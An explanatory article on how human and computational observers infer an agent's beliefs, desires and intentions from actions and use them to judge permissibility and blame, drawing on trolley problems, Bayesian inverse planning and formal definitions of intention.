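# How an Observer, Human or Machine, Infers Intentions and Judges Whether an Action Was Permissible

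## What a moral observer has to work out

An observer (a person or program that watches someone act and judges what they did) can usually see the action and its results, but not the reasons behind it. Most moral verdicts depend on those reasons. A hard shove on a station platform may be an assault or a rescue, depending on what the person shoving believed and wanted. Psychologists and computer scientists have built formal models of how an observer uses the behaviour of an agent (the person or system being judged) to guess what is in the agent's mind, then uses that guess to reach a verdict. Much of the testing relies on stories that philosophers wrote, especially two about a runaway trolley.

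### Two trolley cases

A trolley with failed brakes is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. A bystander can throw a switch and send it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. The philosopher Philippa Foot devised the puzzle with the driver making the choice. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the choice to a bystander and then added a short stretch of rail that loops the side track back towards the five. In this loop variant, the trolley would still reach the five if the one person's body were not heavy enough to stop it.

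The death toll is the same in both cases, but the one person plays a different part in the rescue. Thomson's test is to suppose that he vanished just before the bystander touched the switch. The bystander could still save the five in the side-track case, and nobody would die, but could no longer save them in the loop case. So on the usual reading, the collision with the man on the side track is a side effect, an outcome the agent foresees but does not act to bring about. The collision on the loop is intended as a means, though not as an end, and is therefore part of the agent's reason for acting. The doctrine of double effect, a long-standing principle, holds that a harm may be permissible as a side effect but impermissible as a means or an end.

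Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, put cases like these to about 5,000 visitors to a website and asked whether acting was morally permissible. 89 percent said yes for a plain side track, and 56 percent said yes when the man's own body slowed the train. The two stories also differ in small ways besides the man's role, so the 33-point gap probably overstates the effect of his role. In a closer match for the second story, a heavy object slows the train and the man merely stands in front of it. 72 percent approved of acting in that version, which makes 16 points a better estimate of the effect.

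Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) found the same gap in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, a study of 70,000 people. On average across countries, 81 percent favoured throwing the switch in the side-track case and 72 percent in the loop case, and every country in the dataset showed a gap in that direction. The researchers asked what the man at the switch should do, which is close to asking whether the act is permissible but not the same, and their volunteers skewed young, male and educated. Both samples are imperfect, but both show that people find the loop less acceptable, though a majority still accept it.

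Thomson knew that some people feel more discomfort about the loop, but she thought that an extra bit of track could not make a major moral difference and that the bystander may throw the switch in both cases. Whether she is right about the ethics is a separate question from why people's verdicts follow this pattern, and the people themselves are little help in explaining it. Hauser and colleagues had usable explanations from 330 participants who accepted the side track but rejected pushing a man off a footbridge into the train's path. Of these participants, 70 percent failed to identify any factual difference between the two cases. For the closely matched pair, the researchers had only 23 usable explanations, 3 of which identified a difference. That second sample is tiny, but anyone modelling the observer would still do better to fit the pattern of verdicts than the reasons people give for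 them.

### Belief, desire and intention

A belief is what the agent takes to be true, including what would follow from each possible action. A desire is what the agent wants to be the case. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, ran experiments that vary the two separately. In one story, Jenny, a student in a sculpture class, welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding, and the heat burns the partner's hand. Jenny may want to burn the hand or only to join the metal, and she may or may not expect the heat to travel.

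This gives four possible Jennys, and a film of the welding would look the same for all of them. The first attacks her partner. The second knows about the heat and doesn't want to hurt anyone but welds anyway, which is callous or at least reckless. The third hopes for an injury that she doesn't expect, and it happens by luck. The fourth has an accident.

Intention is harder to define. On one standard philosophical definition, which Cushman cites, an outcome is intentional if the agent both wanted it and foresaw it. This works well enough for Jenny but poorly for the trolley cases. No decent bystander wants the trolley to hit the man on the loop or the man on the side track for its own sake, so the definition treats the two cases alike. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, use a different definition, taken partly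 from the philosopher Michael Bratman. An intention is a plan the agent commits to, chosen to bring about what the agent desires given what the agent believes about how the world works. Hitting the man is a step in the loop plan but not in the side-track plan.

People can disagree about how much of the harm is part of the plan. In the loop case, the bystander needs the trolley to hit the man but arguably does not need him to die, and Awad and colleagues note that many people find it hard to decide whether his death is intended or merely foreseen.

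### Four verdicts

Once the observer has worked out what Jenny believed, wanted and planned, the observer still has more than one verdict to give. People do not distinguish these verdicts in ordinary speech.

An act is permissible if morality allows it, which is a yes-or-no question, whereas wrongness comes in degrees. The two usually go together, but philosophers have found cases where they don't. Thomson thinks the bystander may turn the trolley, but is inclined to add that he wrongs the man it kills, because the man never volunteered his life. She also distinguishes what is worse from what is forbidden. Suppose a surgeon has poisoned five patients and now repents. If he lets them die, he will have killed five people, which is worse than killing one, but he still may not cut up a healthy visitor to give them organs.

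Blameworthiness is how much blame the agent deserves for an outcome, and luck affects it. Cushman describes two men, Hal and Peter, who drive home drunk from the same bar and lose control on the same snowy roads. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine in Massachusetts. Peter hits and kills a girl and faces at least two and a half years in prison. Their driving seems equally wrong, but most people would hesitate to give them the same sentence.

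Cushman measured this split with eight stories like Jenny's, varying the agent's belief, the agent's desire and whether the harm occurred. Some participants rated how wrong the behaviour was and others how much blame the agent deserved. For wrongness, belief accounted for 62 percent of the variation within a story, desire for 21 percent and harm for only 3 percent. For blame, belief accounted for 50 percent, desire for 13 percent and harm for 22 percent. So blame, too, depends more on the agent's mental state than on the outcome. Belief also outweighed desire in both ratings. Cushman finds this intuitive, since a host who serves a cake he believes is poisonous does wrong even if he wishes nobody ill, while a host who hopes the cake is poisonous without believing it does not.

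An observer also has to work out what the act reveals about the agent's character. A bystander might divert the trolley from five people to one because he has hated that one for years. As Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues remark, people can do the right thing for the wrong reasons. An observer could consistently judge that the bystander acted permissibly and that he is dangerous. Conversely, if Thomson's repentant surgeon did cut up the visitor, Thomson would call the killing wrongful but also a well-intentioned effort to save lives.

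In *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the psychology, Guglielmo (2015) points out that researchers have used "responsible" to mean that someone caused an outcome, had a duty or deserves blame, so two studies of "responsibility" may have measured different things.

### Reasoning backwards from the act

Cushman's participants were told what Jenny thought and wanted. Guglielmo observes that people usually have to infer such things, and that one inference influences another. When someone does something she believes will cause harm, observers tend to conclude that she wanted the harm.

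The standard formal tool for this kind of inference is Bayes' rule. An observer starts with a degree of belief in each possible explanation, called the prior. On seeing the evidence, the observer multiplies each prior by the likelihood, which is how probable that evidence would be if the explanation were true. Dividing by the total over all the explanations makes the results add up to one, and gives the degree of belief after the evidence, the posterior. With h for a hypothesis, d for the data and a sum that runs over every hypothesis h′ under consideration:

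P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

*Computational Social Psychology*, a later survey of formal models by Cushman, illustrates the rule with a wet thwack from the kitchen. A dropped egg, water balloon or loaf of bread could have caused it. Eggs and loaves have high priors because they often fall in kitchens, while eggs and balloons have high likelihoods because they make that noise. The egg is the best explanation because only it has both. Priors also explain some judgments that look like favouritism. Someone who excuses a friend's rudeness but condemns the same rudeness in a stranger may have more past evidence of the friend's good manners.

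To get a likelihood, the observer needs a generative model, meaning a model of how hidden causes produce what anyone can see. For noises in a kitchen it covers what falling objects sound like. For actions it has to cover how people choose, and the usual starting point is expected utility. Each possible result of an action has a utility, a number for how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of the action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each result is:

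EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

where a is an action and s runs over the states it might lead to. Belief enters the formula as the probabilities and desire as the utilities, which is why a single choice carries information about both.

A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest expected utility. Real people slip, and a model without slips is brittle: one careless move would have zero probability under the true explanation, and no later evidence could bring that explanation back. Modellers therefore often assume a softmax choice rule, under which better options are more likely but never certain:

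P(a) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ exp(β × EU(a′))

The sum runs over all the available actions, and the parameter β sets how reliable the agent is. When β is zero, the agent picks at random, and as β grows, the agent comes closer to always choosing the best option.

An example with invented numbers shows how the parts work together. Jenny can weld at once, or she can first fetch a clamp so that her partner can let go. A finished weld is worth 3 to her, fetching the clamp is worth −1, and her partner's burn is worth −3 if she minds it and +3 if she wants it. β is 1, and the example omits the case in which Jenny hopes for a burn but does not expect one.

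| Jenny's mind | EU of welding at once | EU of clamping first | Chance she welds at once | Prior | Posterior after she welds at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the burn and expects it | 6 | 2 | 98% | 2% | 4% |
| Expects the burn but does not want it | 0 | 2 | 12% | 38% | 9% |
| Neither wants nor expects it | 3 | 2 | 73% | 60% | 87% |

An observer who sees Jenny weld at once should conclude that she most likely did not know about the heat. If a classmate then mentions that Jenny burned her own fingers the same way last week, the bottom row is ruled out, and the probability that she wanted the burn rises from 4 to 30 percent. Her movement is the same, but information about her beliefs alone has made a bad desire much more probable, much as Guglielmo describes in human observers.

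### From the act to the verdict, and on to other people

The whole task, in order, looks like this:

1. The observer notes the action and the situation, including the options the agent passed up.
2. For each combination of beliefs and desires the agent might have, the observer works out how likely such an agent would be to act this way.
3. Bayes' rule combines those likelihoods with the priors and gives a posterior over the agent's beliefs and desires.
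4. From the likely beliefs and desires the observer reconstructs the agent's plan, and sorts the outcomes into intended outcomes and side effects.
5. The observer reaches a verdict, which may concern permissibility, wrongness, blame or character.

Hardly anyone thinks people carry out this calculation exactly. Cushman treats most Bayesian models as descriptions of an ideal solution to the observer's problem, and notes that exact Bayesian inference is too demanding to perform except in special cases. People presumably use shortcuts that approximate the answer, and how closely they do so should be tested one step at a time.

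People also share their moral verdicts, and listeners use them to judge the speaker. Awad and colleagues cite experiments in which people who endorse sacrificing one to save five seem less trustworthy to others and attract fewer social partners. In their own data, support for throwing the switch in the side-track case was higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships (a correlation of 0.67). They suggest that where friends are hard to replace, people avoid opinions that make others trust them less. This is a conjecture based on a comparison of about two dozen countries, and the experiments on trustworthiness came from Western ones. It also assumes that social pressure affects people's answers even when they are responding to a website rather than a friend. Awad and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that the pressure might change what people think as well as what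 they are willing to say.

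## Inferring beliefs and desires from actions

Jenny made one choice, to weld at once, and an observer could interpret it with a table of three possible minds. Most behaviour is a sequence of actions, such as crossing a room, opening a drawer, stopping and going back. To work out how probable the whole sequence would be under a particular desire, an observer needs a planner, a procedure that takes a goal and a set of beliefs and returns the actions that someone who held them would probably take. Inverse planning runs this procedure backwards, from actions to goals and beliefs. For each hypothesis about the agent's mind, the planner gives the likelihood of the observed actions, and the observer then uses Bayes' rule, as in Jenny's case, to calculate how probable the hypothesis is.

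In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) compare inferring beliefs and desires from actions to vision, which researchers often describe as computer graphics in reverse. Graphics software computes an image from a scene, while the eye and brain have to recover a scene from an image. Many scenes could produce the same image, just as many combinations of beliefs and desires could produce the same action, so both inferences depend partly on the observer's prior assumptions.

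### Mazes and food trucks

Baker and colleagues tested the idea by having participants watch a figure on a screen move through a maze with obstacles and a few objects, and judge which object it was trying to reach. The planner treats the maze as a Markov decision problem, a standard way to describe step-by-step choices by listing the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, and the effect and cost of each action. The figure can stay where it is or move one square in any of eight directions. A straight move has a cost of 1, a diagonal move √2, and standing still 1, so waiting only adds to the total. Costs stop when the figure reaches its goal, so the shortest route is the best plan. The softmax rule lets the figure sometimes deviate from that route.

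If a figure's step shortens its path to one object and lengthens its path to another, that is evidence that it wants the first object. A step that helps equally with both gives no evidence of which one it wants. The observer also has to account for walls, because a figure moving directly away from an object may be taking the shortest path to it around an obstacle. A rule of thumb such as "it wants whatever it is heading towards" would be wrong in that case.

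The planning model also needs assumptions about what goals are like. Baker and colleagues imagine a woman who is walking down a street when she suddenly turns and runs back. She may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand that nobody saw, such as posting a letter. They built one model in which the agent has a single fixed goal, another in which the goal can change, and another that allows subgoals. In three experiments, they asked people to judge a figure's goal while it was moving, to judge afterwards what its goal had been earlier, and to predict what it would do next. They concluded that people's inferences were approximately rational, at least in mazes, and that people can switch between different ideas of what a goal is.

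People seem to assume from early in life that agents take efficient routes. György Gergely and colleagues showed infants an agent that repeatedly jumped over a wall to reach a goal, then removed the wall. The infants looked longer when the agent made the same curved jump than when it went straight to the goal. Psychologists read longer looking as surprise.

The maze model assumes that the figure can see the entire maze, so its beliefs always match the facts. This is a serious limitation for studying moral judgment, where Cushman found that belief counts for more than desire. In 2017, Baker, Julian Jara-Ettinger, Saxe and Tenenbaum published a food-truck study that extended inverse planning to agents who may be ignorant or mistaken, so an observer has to infer belief and desire together.

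Food trucks are a useful example because a hungry person can only choose among the trucks she knows about. If Alice walks past a Korean truck and a Lebanese truck to reach a Mexican one, an observer can infer that she prefers Mexican food and knew the truck was there. The observer can infer her preference even when the Mexican truck is absent. In another case, Alice can see the Korean truck from her office but has to go round the corner to see what is parked in the other space. She goes, finds the Lebanese truck, and comes back to buy Korean food. She would have stopped at the first truck if she liked Korean food best, and stayed at the second if she liked Lebanese food best. Her walk makes sense if she wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be round the corner. A model that assumes Alice already knows where every truck is can only treat the detour as a mistake.

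### How a verdict of malice depends on assumed competence

The same calculation applies to moral choices. Suppose an agent throws a switch and diverts a trolley from a track with one person on it to a track with two. An observer assigns a prior probability of 0.9 to the agent wanting as few deaths as possible and 0.1 to the agent wanting as many as possible. The utility of each option is minus the number of deaths for the first kind of agent and plus the number of deaths for the second. Both kinds know how many people are on each track.

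When the softmax parameter β is 1, an agent who wants to minimise deaths throws the switch by mistake 27 percent of the time, and an agent who wants to maximise deaths throws it 73 percent of the time. Multiplying these likelihoods by the priors, 0.9 and 0.1, gives 0.242 for the well-meaning agent and 0.073 for the malicious one. The posterior probability of malice is 0.073 divided by the sum of the two, or 0.23.

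| The switch | β | Chance that a minimiser throws it | Chance that a maximiser throws it | Posterior for malice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one person to two | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.10 |
| From one person to two | 1 | 27% | 73% | 0.23 |
| From one person to two | 2 | 12% | 88% | 0.45 |
| From one person to two | 5 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 0.94 |
| From five people to one | 1 | 98% | 2% | 0.002 |

The act and the prior are the same in the first four rows, and the posterior for malice rises from 0.10 to 0.94 only because the observer assumes a more rational agent. A clumsy person might well send the trolley the wrong way by mistake, but a highly competent person who does so probably meant to. Two observers can therefore watch the same film, reason correctly and still disagree about whether the man at the switch is a murderer, if one takes him for a panicking passer-by and the other for a trained signalman.

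For these two hypotheses the arithmetic reduces to one line:

posterior odds of malice = prior odds × exp(β × d)

where d is the number of extra deaths the switch causes. The prior odds here are 1 to 9, so malice becomes the better explanation once β passes about 2.2. Because β multiplies d, assuming a more reliable agent has the same effect as raising the stakes. Repetition works in the same way, and an agent who makes the bad switch twice with β at 1 looks exactly as suspicious as one who makes it once with β at 2.

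An observer who assumes that an agent is very competent should also consider that the agent may have mistaken beliefs. Suppose the observer moves 0.1 of the prior from the well-informed minimiser to a minimiser who has misread the tracks and thinks the switch will save a life. This agent throws the switch as often as the malicious one. With β at 5, the posterior for malice falls from 0.94 to 0.49, and no higher value of β raises it above one half. The figure in the table was high partly because the hypotheses did not include this innocent explanation.

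### Where the prior comes from

The prior of 0.9 was invented, and when an act is ambiguous the inference depends heavily on it. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie argue in *Presumed Innocent?* that people use something like it in moral cases. They start by noting that any action has many effects. A student who raises her hand signals that she knows the answer, but she also catches the eye of the person behind her, moves the air and perhaps hits a classmate who has just stood up. Assuming that she acts efficiently does not show which effect she intended, since raising a hand can be an efficient way to produce several of them.

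Levine and colleagues propose that observers have a good intention prior. When an action has one morally good and one morally bad effect, observers presume that the agent intended the good one and not the bad one, unless further evidence overturns the presumption. Levine and colleagues liken this to the presumption of innocence in law, and report the first experimental support for it, from both adults and preschool children. They leave open whether the prior is learned from experience or innate, and whether it covers only judgments about harm or extends beyond morality to evaluation in general. They also take no position on whether intending the good effect is enough to count as having a good intention.

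Trolley stories suit a test of the presumption because throwing the switch is an unfamiliar act that saves some people and kills others. In the usual version, though, the death toll also supports the charitable reading. An observer with no presumption, who starts with a probability of 0.5 for malice, would still end at 0.018 after seeing the trolley diverted from five people to one (with β at 1). To measure the prior on its own, an experimenter would do better to set one life against one. Then d is zero, the act is equally likely under both hypotheses, and any charity the observer shows must come from the prior.

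A general prior about people gives way to a view of one person as that person's choices accumulate. Molly Crockett's research group has studied this with a task in which someone repeatedly chooses between more money for themselves with more painful electric shocks for a stranger, and less money with fewer shocks. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, describe the value of the more harmful option as

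V(harm) = (1 − κ) × Δm − κ × Δs

Here Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ is the agent's harm aversion. A softmax rule turns V into a probability of choosing harm. An agent with κ at 0.7 breaks even at about 2.3 units of money per shock, and an agent with κ at 0.3 at about 0.43. That is a little over a fivefold difference, about the same as between the "good" and "bad" agents in the group's experiments.

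Participants predicted each agent's next choice, saw what the agent did and tried again. In the model that Yu and colleagues favour, the observer holds a belief about the agent's κ together with a degree of uncertainty about it. After each choice the belief moves in the direction of the surprise, and it moves further when the observer was less certain:

new belief ∝ old belief + uncertainty × prediction error

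The model accounted for 87 percent of the variance in predictions in the laboratory and 76 percent online, and did better than a simpler learning rule that ignores uncertainty. To make a prediction, it puts the current belief about κ into the same equation that describes people's own choices. So people seem to predict others' moral decisions with much the same calculation they use to make their own.

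People were less certain about the bad agent's character than about the good agent's, and revised their view of the bad agent more readily. This difference disappeared when people predicted how well two basketball players would score, which suggests that it has something to do with moral character and not just with how people learn about low and high performers. Yu and colleagues think the difference may make forgiveness easier, because people stay open to correcting a bad first impression.

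*A Computational Phenotype of Disrupted Moral Inference in Borderline Personality Disorder* (Siegel, Curwell-Parry and colleagues, 2020) found the asymmetry again when comparing 106 people without the disorder with 20 untreated patients. The disorder often involves unstable relationships and difficulty forgiving. The asymmetry was much weaker in the patients, who were surer of their view of the bad agent and slower to change it. They had also expected worse of both agents before seeing any choices. Siegel and colleagues suggest that a decent agent may therefore have surprised them more and a harmful one less, which would link the patients' learning to these expectations. A further 23 patients who had completed group therapy revised their view of the bad agent faster than the untreated patients. Whether the therapy caused this is unclear, because the researchers didn't assign patients to the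 groups at random and people the therapy wasn't helping tended to drop out.

### Motives that involve other people

An observer also has to decide which desires to consider. In *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009), an agent can want another agent to succeed or fail, as when one figure helps or hinders another that is trying to climb a hill or open a box. The planner then has to include both figures, because whether a push helps depends on where the pushed figure was trying to go.

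A single choice can also be evidence about several motives. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) studied how people interpret a television game in which two players compete for a pot of money. Each secretly chooses to split or steal. If both split, they take half each; if only one steals, the thief takes everything; if both steal, they get nothing. A player who cared only about money would steal, yet contestants on the real programme split about half the time. An observer who sees a player split might conclude that he values fairness, or that he values looking fair in front of a studio audience. Houlihan and colleagues included money, fairness and reputation as motives in their model, and used the inferred motives to predict how observers would expect players to feel about the result. Adding the two social motives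 to money improved the predictions for nearly all of the 20 emotions they tested.

The relationship between two people can itself be something to infer. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, return to the food truck, where Alice and Bob now buy one burrito and take bites from it in turn. A standard model concludes that both of them wanted some burrito. Most people would also conclude that Alice and Bob are close friends or a couple. The extended model gets there by adding a social cost to the physical one:

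cost = effort + discomfort

discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ

Risk is how much the action exposes the two people to each other, regardless of their relationship. I is the intimacy of that relationship, and γ controls how intimacy reduces the discomfort. In an invented example, if the risk of biting the same burrito is 4 and γ is 1, the discomfort is 3.6 for two colleagues (I = 0.1) and 0.4 for a couple (I = 0.9). If a knife is on the counter and the cost of fetching it is 1, colleagues will cut the burrito in half, so sharing bites is strong evidence that the two are a couple. If the nearest knife is at the far end of the park and the cost of fetching it is 5, even colleagues will share bites, so the observer learns much less from seeing it.

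In six preregistered experiments with 1,554 participants, Chen and colleagues found that people's judgments followed this logic in both directions. Participants inferred how much two people wanted the food when told how close they were, and how close they were when told how much they wanted it. The same pattern held for sharing a sleeping bag, lending an unlocked phone and confiding the details of a breakup. The model's predictions correlated with average human judgments at about 0.99 in both the food and non-food studies. A model that left out relationships could not match people's judgments, and neither could one that treated intimate acts as direct signs of intimacy and ignored hunger and effort.

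Those correlations are between averages over many people and stories, which removes most of the noise, and they are weak evidence of how any single observer reasons. A language model also listed what else the two people could have done and rated each option, so part of the success is due to that step. The more important limitation for moral purposes is that Chen and colleagues' model treats the pair as one planner with shared aims. They acknowledge that this leaves out cases where one person goes along reluctantly or does not consent, which are often the cases where an observer most needs to know what each person wanted.

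### Odd desires or poor planning

Each extra motive gives the observer another way to explain the same act, and observing more behaviour can't always settle which explanation is right. In the softmax rule, β and utility appear only as a product, so an agent who cares half as much about everything but chooses twice as reliably behaves the same way. Reversing the sign of both also leaves behaviour unchanged. For example, an agent who wants to minimise deaths but has a β of −1 tends to pick whichever option is worse by his own standards. He diverts the trolley from one person to two 73 percent of the time, just like the killer with a β of 1. Further observation can't distinguish them, because they have the same choice probabilities at every switch.

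The AI researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot separate odd desires from poor planning. An observer can reasonably rule out an agent who reliably defeats his own goals, because hardly anyone is that bad at pursuing them, but the behaviour itself gives no grounds for doing so. Milder versions of the problem are common. A man who forgets his sister's birthday every year may not care about her, or he may care a good deal and be bad at remembering dates.

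One response is to describe poor planning more realistically. A softmax agent always works out the best course of action but sometimes does something else, so its mistakes never come from failing to think ahead. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) points out that such models cannot explain how someone locks himself out of his own house. The agent in the paper's model can go wrong in three ways. It can temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, much as people misspell words. It plans only a limited number of steps ahead, acts on that partial plan and then plans again. It also sometimes carries out an action it did not intend.

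The first test was a maze with three coloured gems, some behind locked doors, and single-use keys. In one film, the agent uses a key to open the first of two doors between it and the red gem without collecting the other two keys, and gets stuck at the second door. As soon as the first door opened, participants on average concluded that the agent wanted the red gem, although they could see that it would never get there. The model of Alanqary and colleagues gave the same result. The softmax planner instead shifted its estimate towards the yellow gem, the only one still reachable without a key, because an agent with perfect foresight would not put a gem it wanted out of reach.

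The second test used lettered blocks that an agent stacks to spell one of five words. When the agent stacked "paer", people understood that the agent meant "pear", while the softmax planner favored a word like "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from there. Across all the films, the new model correlated with average human judgments at 0.87 for the maze and 0.86 for the blocks, higher than any alternative. It did slightly worse than simpler models on maze films in which the agent's only errors were false steps. The studies were small, with 16 films each and usable answers from 18 and 27 people, but the softmax planner's failures are still instructive because almost no human observer would misinterpret the actions that way.

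This only partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann. Different kinds of error produce different sequences of actions, so a detailed model of error can distinguish explanations that a single number such as β cannot separate. But the observers in these experiments also knew that the agent wanted one of three gems or one of five words. An agent who wanted to lock the red gem away from everyone could have taken the same path. The model would classify this agent as short-sighted, because its list of goals did not include sabotage. People presumably use similar lists to interpret one another, and in ordinary life those lists are mostly right. When people make moral judgments, however, they often disagree about which goals belong on the list.

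Even if an agent is perfectly rational, an observer may not be able to work out all its beliefs from its actions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an AI system that always takes the action it expects will best serve a purpose the observer knows. They also assume that the system's beliefs about the effects of its own actions are correct in the setting where the observer has watched it. They show that two different models of the world can fit everything the observer has seen, yet would lead the system to take opposite actions in a new setting.

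Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. The new setting contains patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Working through the equations for the two models gives these rates of success:

| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| The original patients, under either model | 40% | 60% |
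| Patients on the second drug, under the first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, under the second model | 80% | 40% |

The two models also imply the same frequency for each combination of outcome and blood pressure level among the original patients, so no amount of data on those patients would distinguish them. For the new patients, the system might believe B is better by as much as 80 percentage points or worse by as much as 40, so the observer cannot predict which treatment it will choose. But Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one action. This condition is more likely to hold when the circumstances of the new setting were already common in the old one.

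They also prove that an observer cannot recover from behaviour alone how harmful or how fair an agent believes its decisions to be. Human observers use background knowledge to overcome this limit. For example, they assume that Jenny understands heat and metal roughly as they do, or they find out that she burned her own fingers last week. Assuming a shared understanding is much less safe when the agent's picture of the world may differ a great deal from the observer's.

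## Telling intended outcomes from side effects

An observer could know exactly what an agent believed and wanted without knowing what the agent intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates the doctrine with two bomber pilots, each certain that his raid will kill the same number of civilians. The first aims to weaken the enemy's resolve by killing them. The second is attacking a military target and expects the deaths as a side effect. Both want to win the war, both foresee the deaths, and neither has to wish the civilians harm, but the deaths help only the first pilot's plan succeed. The doctrine condemns the first pilot but may permit the second.

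A person's intentions also have to be consistent with one another, unlike their desires. In his doctoral thesis, *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, Kleiman-Weiner (2018) borrows Bratman's example of someone who wants a milkshake and also wants to diet. The person can rationally want both, but cannot intend to do both.

So the observer needs a way to find which outcomes of a plan the agent was acting for. Three formal definitions have been proposed, in 2015, 2018 and 2024. Under each, the observer imagines changing something about an outcome and asks whether the agent would still have acted. The definitions don't all use the same change, and in some cases this affects whether the outcome counts as intended.

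### Drawing the decision as a diagram

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues start from an influence diagram, a graph of a decision with three kinds of node. Rectangles stand for choices, circles for states of the world and diamonds for utilities. An arrow from one node to another means the second depends on the first.

In the side-track case, the rectangle represents the choice of whether to throw the switch. It leads to a circle for the track the trolley takes, where the diagram splits into two branches. One shows whether the trolley hits the five people, whether they die and what that is worth to the agent. The other shows the same for the one man. The agent's policy specifies an option for every choice in the diagram, and a rational agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility.

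Suppose the agent values the survival of the five at 5 and the man's death at −1. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also subtract a small amount for throwing a switch, so that an agent with no reason to act does nothing. If that amount is 0.1, throwing the switch is worth 3.9 and leaving it alone is worth 0.

### The outcomes a plan depends on

The 2015 definition has two stages. The first finds the best foreseen outcome of the agent's plan. An "outcome" here means a value for every node in the diagram, so it describes everything that happens. With σ* for the chosen policy and ζ for a possible outcome, the best foreseen outcome F is the one that makes this product largest:

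F = arg max U(ζ) × P(ζ | σ*)

In the side-track case nothing depends on chance, so F is what will happen, which is that the trolley turns, the five live and the man dies. When the outcome is uncertain, F is a single hopeful scenario with no backup plans. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues defend this by comparing it to efficient planning programs, which prepare for a likely course of events and plan again if something else happens.

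The formula can rank a worse outcome above a better one when every outcome is a loss. If a plan has a 90 percent chance of causing one death and a 10 percent chance of causing five, the products are −0.9 and −0.5, so the five deaths rank as the "best" outcome. A modeller can avoid this by counting the lives saved as gains.

The second stage discards the parts of F that the plan did not depend on. An intention is a minimal set of nodes, with their foreseen values, whose removal would change the agent's best policy. "Minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would do the same. Everything else in F is a side effect. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues adapted this definition from formal models of causation, which are used to test whether an effect would still have happened without a suspected cause. In their version, the effect is the agent's plan, and the causes are the reasons for it.

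Here are the results for the two trolley cases from Thomson, with the numbers above:

| Track | What the observer removes | Value of throwing | Value of not throwing | Agent's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Nothing | 3.9 | 0 | Throw |
| Side | The hit on the man and his death | 4.9 | 0 | Throw |
| Side | The survival of the five | −1.1 | 0 | Don't throw |
| Loop | Nothing | 3.9 | 0 | Throw |
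| Loop | The man's death | 4.9 | 0 | Throw |
| Loop | The hit on the man | −0.1 | 0 | Don't throw |

On the side track, the agent would throw the switch whether or not it harmed the man, so the hit and the death are both side effects. On the loop, without the hit, the five would still die and the agent would lose 0.1 for nothing, so the agent intends the hit. But the agent would be happy for the man to survive it, so his death is still a side effect.

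The minimality requirement keeps irrelevant outcomes from being counted as intended. In the side-track case, removing both the survival of the five and the man's death would also change the plan, but only because removing the survival of the five is enough by itself.

Some evidence suggests that people see the difference between the tracks in a similar way. Kleiman-Weiner cites a 2008 study by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues in which participants judged that the agent on the loop acted more intentionally than the agent on the side track. This supports the general contrast, but not the finer claim that the agent on the loop intends the hit and not the death.

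### The side-side track

In both of Thomson's cases the agent makes one choice. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues designed a third layout, the side-side track, to show why an observer has to consider the whole plan. One person is on the main track, in the trolley's path, and five people are on the side track. A second switch on the side track, before the five, can send the trolley onto an empty third track.

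When the agent throws the first switch, an observer sees the trolley turn away from one person and towards five. This looks terrible on its own, but if the agent is about to throw the second switch, it is the first half of a plan in which nobody dies. With the same utilities as before, throwing both switches is worth 0.8 (one life saved, minus the penalty for throwing two switches), throwing only the first is worth −4.1, and doing nothing is worth 0.

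Under the definition, the agent intends both to save the one person on the main track and to spare the five, even though the five were in no danger until the agent acted. Without the one, the agent would have no reason to throw the first switch. Without the five, it would throw the first switch and avoid the burden of the second. The intention also includes throwing the second switch, which has not happened yet, and an observer who left that out would miscount the deaths.

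Kleiman-Weiner tested this layout on 198 people. In the stories, two or five people were on the side track, and the second switch had a 0, 40, 90 or 100 percent chance of being broken. Participants learned whether the agent had thrown the first switch, then judged what he intended, how he felt about risk, and whether he had acted permissibly. When they thought he did not mean to kill anyone, they expected him to throw the second switch.

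The broken switch makes his motives ambiguous. If it has a 90 percent chance of failing and there are five people on the side track, throwing the first switch raises the expected number of deaths from 1 to 4.5. An agent who does so might want to kill the five, or might prefer a small chance of saving everyone to the certainty of losing one. Participants tended to see such agents as risk-takers, as the model predicted. Across all the questions in the study, the model's predictions correlated with average answers at 0.96. This correlation tests the diagram, the assumed attitudes to risk and the prior about good and bad motives together, so it supports the definition of intention only indirectly.

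### Holding an outcome fixed

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) reformulates the idea using causal models. A causal model consists of variables and equations that show how each variable depends on others. In the loop case, TH is 1 if the trolley hits the man, D is 1 if he dies, and TS is 1 if the trolley stops before it reaches the five. The equations are D = TH and TS = TH. The agent also assigns a probability to each situation it might be in and a utility to each complete way things could turn out.

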